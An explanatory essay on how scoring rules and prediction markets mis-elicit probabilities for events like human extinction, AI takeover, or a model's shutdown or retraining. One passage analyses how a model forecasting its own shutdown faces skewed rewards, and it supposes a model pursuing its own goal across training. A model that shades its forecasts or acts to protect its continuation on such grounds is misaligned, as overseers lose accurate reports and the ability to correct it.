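# Scoring forecasts of events that the scorer may not survive to observe

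## What does a scoring rule need in order to reward honesty?

A scoring rule is a formula that compares a stated probability with what happened and returns a number. Weather services, forecasting websites and economists use such rules to grade forecasters and sometimes to pay them, and AI developers now use them to train language models. The rules work well for rain, elections and inflation figures. But people also want to know the probability that humanity will go extinct this century, that AI systems will take control away from people, or that a developer will shut down a particular model. In each case, one possible outcome may remove the scorer or the forecaster, or make the payment useless, which would violate conditions that ordinary scoring rules rely on.

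### Scoring a single probability

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as a 20% chance of rain tomorrow. One day's weather cannot show whether that forecast was right, since rain should follow a 20% forecast one time in five. The grader therefore needs a scale, and a bad one can encourage forecasters to misreport what they expect. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that weather forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their grade than to work out the weather, and so did not report what they expected. His remedy was to penalize the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. He added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs from 0, the best score, to 2. In his worked example, it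 rained on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts scored 0.19, where saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The version now usual for yes/no questions uses only one of the two squared gaps, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 20% chance. If she reports 20%, her penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not, so she expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she reports 10% instead, she expects 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.17. Reporting 30% gives the same expected penalty as reporting 10%. In general, if she believes q and reports p, her expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term reflects her uncertainty, and her report doesn't affect it. The second term is zero only if she reports what she believes.

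Not every reasonable-looking formula has this property. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus starts with a naive rule in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening gets the best expected score by reporting 0%. Metaculus instead bases its scores on the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of that probability. The table gives the same forecaster's expected score for five reports under each rule.

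| Report | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected naive score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.183 | −0.640 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.170 | −0.545 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.160 | −0.500 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.170 | −0.526 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0.50 |

A forecaster's best report is the same under the Brier and logarithmic scores, but the two scores treat extreme forecasts differently. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains about 0.009 on the log score if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. Under the Brier score, the same move adds less than 0.02 to the penalty for being wrong. This matters for rare disasters because the Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. The log score does distinguish them, but it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong. Metaculus avoids that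 by accepting only values from 0.1% to 99.9%, so a user who thinks a catastrophe has a one in ten thousand chance of happening cannot enter that probability.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects no better score from any other report than from her actual belief, and strictly proper if she expects a worse score from every other report. They trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to Good in 1952. The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper, the naive rule is not proper, and any strictly convex function of the probabilities generates a strictly proper rule. The definition concerns only the forecaster's own expectation, so even a badly informed forecaster expects her best score from reporting what she believes.

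### Market prices and training rewards

On a prediction market, traders buy and sell a share that pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the event has a 20% chance values the share at 20 cents. If the price is 15 cents, she buys and expects to make 5 cents a share. If it is 30 cents, she sells and expects to make 10. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until nobody with money to stake expects to profit from moving it further, which is why people read a price of 20 cents as a 20% chance. This reading is only approximate, whatever the question is about, because cautious traders stop buying before the price reaches their belief and rich traders move the price more than poor ones.

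Developers train language models on the same principle, with a score in place of money. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and 7,076 yes/no questions about news events with known outcomes, such as whether a certain candidate would win the Portuguese presidential runoff. For each question, the model received only information from before a cutoff date and generated eight answers, each reasoning its way to a probability. A program scored each probability against the outcome. Training then adjusted the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely and those below it less likely. After 200 training steps with the Brier score as the reward, the average penalty on 965 questions kept out of training was 0.165,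 against 0.186 for the untrained model. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions. A second run, with the log score as the reward, ended at nearly the same penalty but with better calibration, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events occurred. A scoring rule's properness determines which report is best, but not how close a finite training run comes to it.

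### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The forecaster's expected penalty was the sum of a term for yes and a term for no. Honesty minimized it because the only weights were her own beliefs, 0.2 and 0.8. The trader's profit and the model's reward have the same structure. For the beliefs to be the only weights, someone has to establish the outcome whether it is yes or no (observation), the payment has to reach the forecaster (delivery), and a given payment has to be worth the same to the forecaster in every outcome (equal value). If one term is missing, or is multiplied by a factor that the other isn't, the best report differs from the forecaster's belief, and the difference grows with the imbalance.

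Scorers already fail to observe the outcomes of many everyday questions. A question's resolution is the moment when someone establishes the answer and scores or pays on it. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects a model's forecasts one evening, looks up the outcomes the next evening and trains the model on the results. Over five days, the system found no outcome for an average of 36% of the questions, sometimes because a source was late and sometimes because organisers had postponed or cancelled the event, and it discarded them. Turtel and colleagues also left out questions without an unambiguous answer. Dropping questions does no harm to honesty as long as a yes is as likely to go missing as a no. If one answer goes missing more often, a model trained on the remaining questions learns to underestimate how often that answer occurs. The data may not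 show that anything is missing. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated some 52,000 training questions from news articles, one per article. Questions collected this way can only cover events after which somebody was still publishing news.

Even without a catastrophe, forecasters may not be rewarded according to their scores, because contest organisers regularly give prizes for rank instead. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who believe 80% and 90%, in a contest where only the better score wins a prize. If both are honest, the 80% forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she claims something above 90%, she wins whenever it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The organiser still computes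 a proper score, but because the prize depends on rank, her best strategy is to exaggerate. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on the website Kaggle explained afterwards that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, and had picked the submission with the best chance of a top-five finish.

Equal value is harder to check because it concerns the forecaster's life outside the forecast. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness. She would have more use for extra money if he recovered, so an observer who sees her bet eagerly on his recovery cannot tell whether she thinks it likely or values the winnings more in that case. Economists call this difference in value state-dependent utility, and Tsakas shows that infinitely many combinations of belief and valuation fit the same bets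 equally well. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory derives beliefs from choices, conceded in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, and said he would live with it until somebody found something better. In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) find that an expert's other stakes in an event also affect the probabilities that scoring rules elicit.

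A scorer can also create unequal value by the way it adds up the scores. Metaculus averages a user's score over the whole period for which a question is open. A question such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve yes on any day, but it can resolve no only at the end. If an early landing cut the averaging period short, the days before it would count for more after a yes than after a no, and users would gain by starting near 100% and coming down later. Metaculus therefore keeps the remaining days in the average, with a score of zero. (A question about extinction by a given year has the same shape.)

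Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *AlphaBet* that a model's training can also distort the incentives of a proper score. A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), subtracts the group's average from each answer's score and divides the result by the spread of the group's scores. Subtracting the average is harmless, but the spread can differ between outcomes, so after the division a point of score changes the model's weights more under one outcome than another. They prove that, in the limit of large groups, training pushes the model towards probabilities proportional to q/σ, where q is the probability that the evidence supports for an outcome and σ is the spread of the scores when that outcome occurs. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but barely changed the accuracy of the model's top guess. Turtel and colleagues had left out the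 division, also to preserve the proper score's incentives.

### Four events that break the conditions

Human extinction breaks all three conditions, but only if it happens. If people are still alive at the deadline, somebody records a no and pays on it, as with any other question. If they are not, nobody can record the yes, pay or collect, and money has no use. Leaderboard points fail in the same way. The expected score of the forecaster who believes 20% therefore has no term for yes, and the remaining term rewards low numbers whatever she believes.

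An AI takeover that leaves people alive is harder to classify. The survivors would presumably know what had happened, so observation can hold, although after a gradual loss of control they might disagree about whether the question had resolved. Delivery depends on whether exchanges, banks and courts still honour old obligations under whoever is in charge. Equal value almost certainly fails, because even a payment that arrives in full can buy only what the new rulers allow. That may be nothing, but a dollar might matter more than before to a survivor who can still buy food or safety. The direction of the error is therefore less obvious than with extinction.

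A model's shutdown leaves people able to observe the outcome, but it can keep them from delivering the reward. Suppose a developer asks a model for the probability that the developer will shut it down within a month. The developer will know whether it did. But a reward in training takes effect only by changing the model's weights, and a developer who has stopped running and training the model would ordinarily have no occasion to change them. In a set-up like that of Han and colleagues, which stores each forecast until the outcome is known, the program could still compute the score after a shutdown, but no further training run would use it. The developer could in principle apply the missing update to the archived weights, but this would make a difference only if someone ran them again. If the month passed without a shutdown, the reward would arrive as usual.

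Retraining alters the weights but leaves them in existence, and observation again holds. Whether delivery holds depends on what counts as the forecaster. If the forecaster is the model as it was when it gave the probability, the reward comes too late and goes to a successor. If the forecaster is the whole line of versions, the reward does arrive, but equal value is in doubt because the old weights made the forecast, and the resulting update to the retrained weights may be larger or smaller than it would have been had the developer left the model alone. If a model pursued some goal of its own across training, retraining might also replace the goal that had made the reward worth having.

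## What does a score reward when one outcome is never paid?

A missing or devalued payment changes the forecaster's best report by an amount that depends on her belief and on four other quantities. She gives probability p to yes. If the answer is yes, w1 is the chance that somebody records it and pays on it, and v1 is what one unit of payment is then worth to her. If the answer is no, the same two quantities are w0 and v0. For rain or elections, w1 is about equal to w0 and v1 to v0, but for extinction or an AI takeover they can differ greatly.

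### The best report

Suppose she reports r, and the rule gives her S(r, yes) after a yes and S(r, no) after a no, where a higher score is better. A score is worth something to her only if it reaches her, so the value she expects is

p · w1 · v1 · S(r, yes) + (1 − p) · w0 · v0 · S(r, no).

The factors in front of the two scores no longer add up to 1. Dividing both by their sum makes them add up to 1 again, and it doesn't change which report is best because the sum does not contain r. After the division, the factor in front of S(r, yes) is

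q = p · w1 · v1 / (p · w1 · v1 + (1 − p) · w0 · v0),

and the factor in front of S(r, no) is 1 − q. This is exactly what a forecaster who believes q would expect if no payment ever went missing. Under a strictly proper rule, that forecaster's only best report is q, so q is also the best report for the forecaster who believes p. The result is simpler in odds, meaning the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

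q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × (w1 · v1) / (w0 · v0).

The last fraction is the bias factor. If it equals 1, the forecaster does best by reporting her true probability, even if the scorer loses half of all outcomes. The derivation assumes that her report does not change any of the five quantities, so it does not cover a forecaster who can influence the outcome. All five quantities are her own estimates. If she thinks survivors have a 10% chance of paying her after a takeover, her best report depends on that 10%, whatever the true chance is.

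Suppose a forecaster gives an AI takeover a 20% chance. She thinks she has a 10% chance of being paid if the answer is yes and is certain of being paid if it is no, and she values the money equally in both cases. Her odds are 1 to 4 and the bias factor is 0.1, so her best report has odds of 1 to 40, or about 2.4%. Over 1,000 such questions, she expects 200 to end in yes and 800 in no. She expects the scorer to record only 20 of the yeses but all of the nos, so about 2.4% of the 820 recorded outcomes would be yes. Someone checking the records would therefore conclude that a forecaster who always said 2.4% was perfectly calibrated and that one who always said 20% had overstated the risk.

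The table gives the best report for several beliefs and bias factors. The factor can be above 1 if, for example, a dollar is worth three times as much to the survivors of a takeover as to people who never went through one.

| Belief | Factor 3 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.1 | Factor 0.01 | Factor 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0% |
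| 20% | 42.9% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 0.25% | 0% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 33.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 81.8% | 47.4% | 8.3% | 0% |

The scoring rule does not affect which report is best, but it affects how much a forecaster loses by giving a different one. Under the Brier score, the forecaster in the takeover example expects a penalty of 0.0448 if she honestly reports 20%, 0.0195 if she reports 2.4%, and 0.0200 if she reports zero. She therefore has a clear reason to abandon 20% but almost no reason to prefer 2.4% to zero. The logarithmic score gives her a reason to prefer 2.4%, because its penalty for a wrong report of zero is infinite.

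### When nobody can pay on a yes

Extinction sets w1 to zero, so the term for yes disappears. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is then (1 − p) · r², which is lowest at r = 0 for every p below 1. A forecaster who gives extinction a 99% chance therefore has the same best report, zero, as one who gives it 1%. She gains less from reporting zero, since she expects only a 1% chance of being paid, but she has no incentive to report a higher number. An automatic payment system that outlived humanity would not help. It could raise w1 to 1, but v1 would still be zero, and the formula uses only their product.

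Assigning extinction a fixed score in advance doesn't remove the incentive to report zero. If the score is the worst possible Brier penalty, 1, the forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is 20% and reports r has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × r². The first term is 0.2 whatever she reports, so zero is still best. To change this, the score for extinction would have to vary with her report, and she would have to care about it.

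### Scores that count only in survival

Philosophers also use scoring rules, without payments, to measure how good it is for a person to hold accurate credences (degrees of belief). In *Epistemic utilities and death* (2026), Alexander Pruss considers a person who adds up these scores over her life. He had conjectured that the chance of dying at an unpredictable moment would make the total improper, but in April 2026 he proved this wrong. His proof seems at first to contradict the bias formula.

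Pruss's proof starts from a person with credences p who may be dead at the next moment. If she is alive (event L), she will know it and will have updated her credences on L, from p to p_L. She gets the score s(p_L) if she lives, where s is any proper rule, and 0 if she dies. Because s is proper, a person with credences p_L expects at least as good a score from p_L as from any other credences q_L. An expectation under p_L equals the expectation under p counting only the cases where she lives, divided by her probability of living, p(L). Multiplying both sides of the comparison by p(L) shows that, judged by her present credences, p earns at least as good a survival-only score as any alternative q. The proof requires p(L) to be above zero and living people to know that they are alive, which Pruss notes is not true of a sleeper.

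Both results hold because they concern different reports. The bias formula assumes that the scorer compares the stated number with the outcome without updating it. Pruss updates the stated credences on survival before scoring them, so a person loses nothing by stating her true credences. But people with very different credences can end up with the same score. Someone who gives human extinction a 5% chance and someone who gives it 95% will both give it 0% after updating on survival, so their scores on that question are equal if they live and zero if they don't. In the proof's final inequality, no other credence does better than the true one, but others may do equally well, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

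Both set-ups compare the outcome with the survival-conditional probability, the probability of the event given that the scorer survives to score it. If payments have equal value and arrive exactly when the scorer survives, q in the bias formula is this probability. In the takeover example it is 2.4%. Someone who thinks that takeovers have a 2.4% chance and always spare the scorer has the same survival-conditional probability, so Pruss's rule would give her the same score. This probability can be useful, for instance to a person deciding how much to save for her own future, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a takeover needs the unconditional probability, 20%.

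### The forecaster's dilemma

Statisticians had already derived the general form of the bias for forecasts of continuous quantities such as rainfall or inflation. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, look for ways to grade forecasts that emphasize one region of outcomes, such as the tails. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) restates their theorem that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes the score improper. If the forecaster believes that an outcome y has density g(y) and the weight is w(y), her best forecast is proportional to w(y) · g(y). With only two outcomes and equal payment values, this is the bias formula, with w1 and w0 as the weights.

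Lerch and colleagues study the opposite distortion. The public tends to judge forecasters after a disaster and to ignore forecasts for uneventful periods. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn people before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309, and sentenced each to six years in prison. The Supreme Court in Rome acquitted the scientists in 2015. If forecasters face judgment only after catastrophes, w0 is zero and the best report is 100%. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same incentive, in which exaggeration carries no penalty if the disaster doesn't happen and brings great credit if it does. Extinction reverses the weights, because only forecasts for uneventful periods can be scored.

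In a simulation, Lerch and colleagues compared a perfect forecaster, who knew the mean of the distribution behind each observation, with an "extremist" who deliberately added 2.5 to that mean. Over all 10,000 observations, the average logarithmic penalty was 1.22 for the perfect forecaster and 5.90 for the extremist. Over only the observations above 1.64, roughly the top 5%, it was 2.30 for the perfect forecaster and 1.88 for the extremist. When outcomes were easy to predict, the perfect forecaster still scored better on the extreme observations, because the extremist's error was penalized too heavily even there. The perfect forecaster therefore risks scoring worse than the extremist mainly where prediction is difficult.

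Lerch and colleagues also describe proper scores that emphasize one region of outcomes, including two from 2011 work by Diks and colleagues. The conditional likelihood score restricts the forecast to that region and then applies the logarithmic score. If the region is survival, a yes/no question about extinction has only one outcome left. After the restriction, every forecast of extinction below 100% gives survival a probability of 1, so they all score the same, as they do under Pruss's rule. The censored likelihood score also scores outcomes outside the region, using the total probability that the forecaster put there. On a yes/no question, this is the ordinary logarithmic score, including the score after a yes that nobody would be there to give. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* builds a family of strictly proper rules by censoring, but a scorer using any of them still has to notice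 when the outcome has fallen outside the region.

### Dividing by the chance of observation

Inverse-probability weighting is survey researchers' standard remedy for data that go missing at a known rate. If they reach only one in ten members of a group, they count each answer from that group ten times. A scorer can do the same by dividing each score by the chance of observing that outcome. With w1 = 0.1, survivors of a takeover would multiply every score by ten. The forecaster who believes 20% and reports 20% then expects a Brier penalty of 0.2 × 0.1 × 6.4 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. She would expect the same penalty if the scorer observed every outcome, and 20% is again her best report.

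The remedy works for any w1 above zero, as long as the scorer knows the forecaster's own estimate of w1. If the scorer pays tenfold but she puts the chance of payment at 2%, the bias factor is 0.2 and her best report is 4.8%. If she puts it at 30%, the factor is 3 and her best report is 43%. It does not help to ask her a second scored question, "If there is a takeover, will you still be able to pay me?" The scorer can pay only when the answer is yes, so her best report is 100%.

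Small values of w1 also require very large payments. At w1 = 0.001, a contest with a top prize of 100 dollars would owe a forecaster up to 100,000 dollars after a takeover, when its organisers are least likely to have the money. They could limit that payment to 100 dollars by cutting the top prize to 10 cents, but forecasters would then have little reason to think carefully. When w1 is zero, the division is undefined, and increasing the payment doesn't help because the forecaster never receives it.

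A scorer can avoid the enlarged payments by correcting the forecast afterwards. If a forecaster reports 2.4% and w1, the chance of observation, is known to be 0.1, dividing her odds of 1 to 40 by 0.1 gives 1 to 4, or 20%. The corrected forecast is only as accurate as the estimate of w1. If w1 is 0.05, the same report implies a belief of 33%, and if it is 0.2, a belief of 11%. Nobody has a record of past takeovers from which to estimate w1.

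### Reading a belief from a bet

Suppose now that the scorer is certain to survive and pay. A report of 2.4% fits a forecaster who gives a takeover a 20% chance and expects money to be worth a tenth as much afterward. It also fits one who gives it a 2.4% chance and expects money to keep its full value, or one who gives it a 50% chance and expects money to be worth a fortieth as much. All three would give the same report under any proper rule and accept the same small bets, because their responses to the scorer's offers depend only on the product of belief and value.

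This is the problem of state-dependent utility. Tsakas illustrates it with the woman whose husband is paralysed. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he does not recover. An observer who assumes that she values money equally in both cases will conclude that she gives his recovery a 90% chance. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he recovers, the same indifference implies 75%, and if it is worth nine times as much, 50%. Observing more of her choices doesn't reveal which probability she holds, because doubling the odds she gives to recovery and halving the relative value of money in that case would explain every choice equally well.

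An extra dollar can be worth more in one outcome than in another, even to someone who cares only about money. Suppose an investor values each extra dollar in inverse proportion to her wealth, and expects to have $50,000 after a takeover and $200,000 otherwise. An extra dollar is then worth four times as much to her after a takeover. If she thinks a takeover has a 20% chance, this multiplies her odds of 1 to 4 by four, so her best report on a question with small stakes is 50%. Pessimists who expect to be poor but alive after a takeover could therefore overstate the risk, and those who expect money to become useless could understate it.

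A scorer who knows exactly how a forecaster values money can reverse the distortion. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) cites a result by Fang and colleagues for people who dislike risk. For each outcome, the scorer calculates the proper score and pays the amount of money that gives this forecaster that much satisfaction. A scorer who knew v1 could likewise divide payments by it, as with w1. But there is no record of how people value money in a world that AI systems control, and if v1 is zero, the division is again impossible.

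### From Ramsey to the impossibility claim

Frank Ramsey, who proposed measuring belief through choices in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, saw part of this difficulty. He called a proposition ethically neutral for a person if its truth in itself makes no difference to how much she values the world, such as that a coin will land heads. If she prefers one prize to another but does not care which goes with heads and which with tails, she believes in heads to degree one half. Ramsey used such propositions to build a scale of how much she values different outcomes, then used the scale to measure her belief in propositions that do matter to her.

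That second step requires the outcomes to be entire worlds, and Ramsey assumed that for any level of value there is a world with that value in which the proposition is true. For extinction, this would require a world without people that the person values as highly as a prosperous future, and somebody who could credibly offer it to her. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) objects more generally to Ramsey's assumption that people maximize expected utility. Real people sometimes don't, yet still seem to have probabilities in mind.

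Savage's 1954 theory assumes that a prize is worth the same whatever event it comes with. Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, challenged this with the case of a sick wife, which Tsakas later adapted. Savage's theory can formally answer this by including the wife's health in the description of the prize. But then it has to consider prizes such as a healthy wife in the event that she has died, or, for extinction, a person enjoying their winnings in a world with no people. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, describes the assumption of equal value as a tacit convention that Savage's axioms do not imply, so the probabilities derived from the theory need not be anyone's beliefs.

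Each extra dollar usually matters less to a forecaster than the one before. A scorer can ignore this effect, the curvature of her utility, only if the payments are small and the rest of her fortune is independent of the event. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that small payments were enough, but Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that independence is also necessary. The investor above doesn't meet that condition however little she stakes, and neither does anyone who expects a takeover to affect her savings.

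Kadane and colleagues, in a chapter that reprints a 1988 article by Kadane and Winkler, compare scoring rules, promissory notes (slips that pay a fixed sum if the event occurs) and lotteries as ways of eliciting a probability. In a lottery, the forecaster chooses between a prize if the event occurs and the same prize with a known chance, which the scorer varies until the forecaster is indifferent. Because there is only one size of prize, the curvature of her utility doesn't matter, so the lottery reveals her true probability even if she is averse to risk, provided that she has no other stake in the event. Scoring rules and notes require both that condition and small payments. If she has other stakes and her utility is curved, all three methods can fail.

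If the prize loses value after a yes, the lottery fails in the same way as a scoring rule. To the forecaster, a prize paid on yes is worth p · w1 · v1. The same prize with a known chance λ is worth λ · (p · w1 · v1 + (1 − p) · w0 · v0), since she can win it whether the outcome is yes or no. She is indifferent when λ equals q, so the lottery again yields 2.4% in the takeover example and 0% for extinction.

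Karni and Safra state the pessimistic conclusion in their title, *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1995). Some theorists replied to such arguments that nothing important was missing, since economists can predict a person's choices equally well whichever combination of belief and value they assume. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, answers that people often want to know someone's beliefs for other purposes. An investor who consults a property expert about house prices wants to use the expert's probability in her own decision, not to predict what the expert will buy. Governments and AI developers who ask about catastrophe also want probabilities to use in their own decisions.

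### Do later methods escape the problem?

Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, and Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment Is Unobservable*, proposed methods that do not assume that money is worth the same to the forecaster in every outcome. One approach assumes a limit to how much satisfaction money can give, so that the elicited probability approaches the true belief as the prizes grow. Tsakas points out that the experimenter must then either pay enormous sums or ask about imaginary ones. A forecaster who dies also cannot benefit from a prize of any size. Jaffray and Karni's other procedure first infers the forecaster's outside stakes from her choices, then elicits her probability. It can account for savings that a takeover would wipe out, but not for a forecaster who cares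 less about money in a world run by AI systems.

Other methods go beyond ordinary bets. Some ask people to choose as if each outcome had a stated probability or had already happened, which gives the experimenter only hypothetical answers. Some infer beliefs from what a person does to change the outcome. Another observes how choices respond to new information and may need a lot of data. According to Tsakas, economists have not accepted any of these as the standard solution.

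Tsakas himself proposes betting on a different event. In his example, the paralysed man joins a drug trial with a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers, but once she knows that, she does not care which pill he took. An experimenter can therefore ask her for two bets on the pill, one that applies if he recovers and one that applies if he doesn't. Suppose she gives recovery a 10% chance with the placebo and 30% with the drug. Her honest probabilities that he took the placebo are then 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he doesn't. The overall chance of the placebo is 50%, which is a fifth of the way from 56.25% to 25%, so she must give recovery a 20% chance overall. The chance that he took the placebo and recovers is then 0.2 × 25% = 5%, and dividing this by the 50% chance of the placebo gives her original belief of 10%.

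This method could in principle work for a takeover with survivors, even if nobody knows w1 or v1. Given a takeover, both sides of the bet pay out in the same kind of world, so the same w1 and v1 multiply both and cancel. w1 and v1 must be above zero, and the thing she bets on must not affect them. Something suitable is hard to find. Tsakas suggests evidence of doubtful reliability, such as a prediction from a doctor who has a 50% chance of being a charlatan. For a takeover, the equivalent might be an expert's warning, but someone would have to establish afterwards, under the new rulers, whether the expert had known anything.

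Nobody can settle a bet after extinction, but bets that pay only if humanity survives can still set a lower limit on the probability that a forecaster gives extinction. Imagine that a coin flip decides between two policies, and that she gives extinction a 21% chance under one and 20% under the other. If humanity survives, she should put the chance that the coin chose the riskier policy at 49.7% instead of 50%. Such a bet can reveal this 49.7%, which implies that she gives extinction at least a 0.6% chance overall. Her actual probability, averaged over the two policies, is 20.5%. The limit comes close to her actual probability only if she thinks the safer policy carries almost no risk. With chances of 41% and 0%, for example, both are 20.5%.

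## What do existing markets and forecasting sites tell us about extinction?

Forecasting sites have run ordinary yes/no questions on human extinction for years, although the bias formula makes zero the best report on all of them. In 2025 and 2026, the values on these questions were mostly between 1% and 14%. The reward for being right cannot explain these values, since it favors a report of zero. Some of the values also contradict each other.

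### The questions and their values

The best-known question is *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which the user jzima posted on Metaculus in November 2017. It closes on 2 January 2100, and forecasters earn points, not money. Metaculus counts as human any biological creature that is descended from people alive around the year 2000 through a chain of live births, or that could have viable offspring with them. AI systems and uploaded minds do not count. The question resolves as no if whoever operates Metaculus knows of at least one living human anywhere in the observable universe.

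Manifold, a website where users bet a play currency called mana, borrows this definition for its market *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* The market resolves no if at least one human is alive on 1 January 2030. The written terms give no condition for resolving yes, an omission that the market's creator described as a joke. He did think of one case in which people who bet on yes could collect their mana, where everyone has uploaded their mind to a computer and no biological humans are left. A trader who cares only about mana should therefore value a yes share by the chance of an extinction that leaves someone to collect, which is far smaller than the chance of extinction.

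Other questions concern AI specifically. will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) is a Metaculus question about the five years after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly what people can) arrives. Another Metaculus question is whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. It counts only disasters that would have been extremely unlikely without substantial involvement of AI in the preceding year. Manifold has a similar market by James Dillard, whose page *Manifold Creator* lists it with the wording in the table.

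| Question | Site | Participants | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will humans go extinct before 2100? | Metaculus | about 1,700 | 1% | November 2025 |
| Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct? | Metaculus | 142 | 2% | October 2025 |
| Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5,000? | Metaculus | 76 | 2% | October 2025 |
| Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100? | Manifold | 814 | 14% | June 2026 |

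Extinction caused by AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, so the 14% on Manifold and the 1% on Metaculus cannot both be right. Forecasts on Metaculus have also contradicted each other. *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) discussed a Metaculus question about which of five AI scenarios would come true. Forecasters gave 11% to the scenario in which AI causes human extinction, which the columnist took to mean extinction before 2050, while the Metaculus forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1.5%. He guessed that different people were answering the two questions.

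A commenter on Manifold's 2030 market found a similar gap by multiplying five Metaculus forecasts: 50% for a weak form of AGI by the start of 2027, 48% for superintelligence within three years of it, 50% for that transition going badly, 75% for an AI catastrophe killing at least 95% of people, and 40% for extinction after such a loss. The product is a 3.6% chance of extinction this decade, while Metaculus at the time gave 1.4% for the whole period to 2100. He warned against taking his figure seriously because the questions do not fit together exactly, but he expected that accounting for the links between them would raise it.

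The two largest real-money exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, do not appear to offer a contract on human extinction. The closest was a Polymarket contract on whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated. According to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*, the contract drew almost a million dollars of trading within hours before the exchange removed it and its record from the website.

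### How wrong could a real-money price stay?

Suppose an exchange offered a ten-year contract on extinction, and yes shares traded at 20 cents. A no share would then cost 80 cents and pay a dollar in ten years if humanity survived. But 80 cents in a savings account at 4% a year would grow to $1.18 in that time. Even a trader certain that humanity will survive would earn more by leaving her money in the bank, so she has no reason to push the price of yes shares down.

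In general, if yes costs y, a no share costs 1 − y. After T years at interest rate i, the same money would have grown to (1 − y)(1 + i)^T. Buying no and holding it to the end is worthwhile only if this is less than a dollar, which means that

y > 1 − 1/(1 + i)^T.

The formula does not include the trader's own estimate of the probability of extinction. If humanity dies out, she loses the use of both her savings and her bet, so she compares the two only for the case in which humanity survives. At a rate of 4% over ten years, the limit is 32.4 cents. The table gives the limit for other rates and periods, including 74 years for a contract that runs from 2026 to 2100.

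| Interest rate | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years | 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 7.6% | 18.0% | 76.9% |
| 4% | 3.8% | 14.5% | 32.4% | 94.5% |
| 8% | 7.4% | 26.5% | 53.7% | 99.7% |

Interest also weakens ten-year markets on ordinary events. If every trader believes that such an event has a 5% chance, they will buy "no" shares only when "yes" costs more than 35.8 cents, but they will buy "yes" shares when those cost less than 3.4 cents, so the price can't fall below that. A market on extinction has no such lower limit, because nobody gains by holding a "yes" share to the end. Any price from zero to 32 cents could persist, whether traders believe that the chance of extinction is 1% or 30%.

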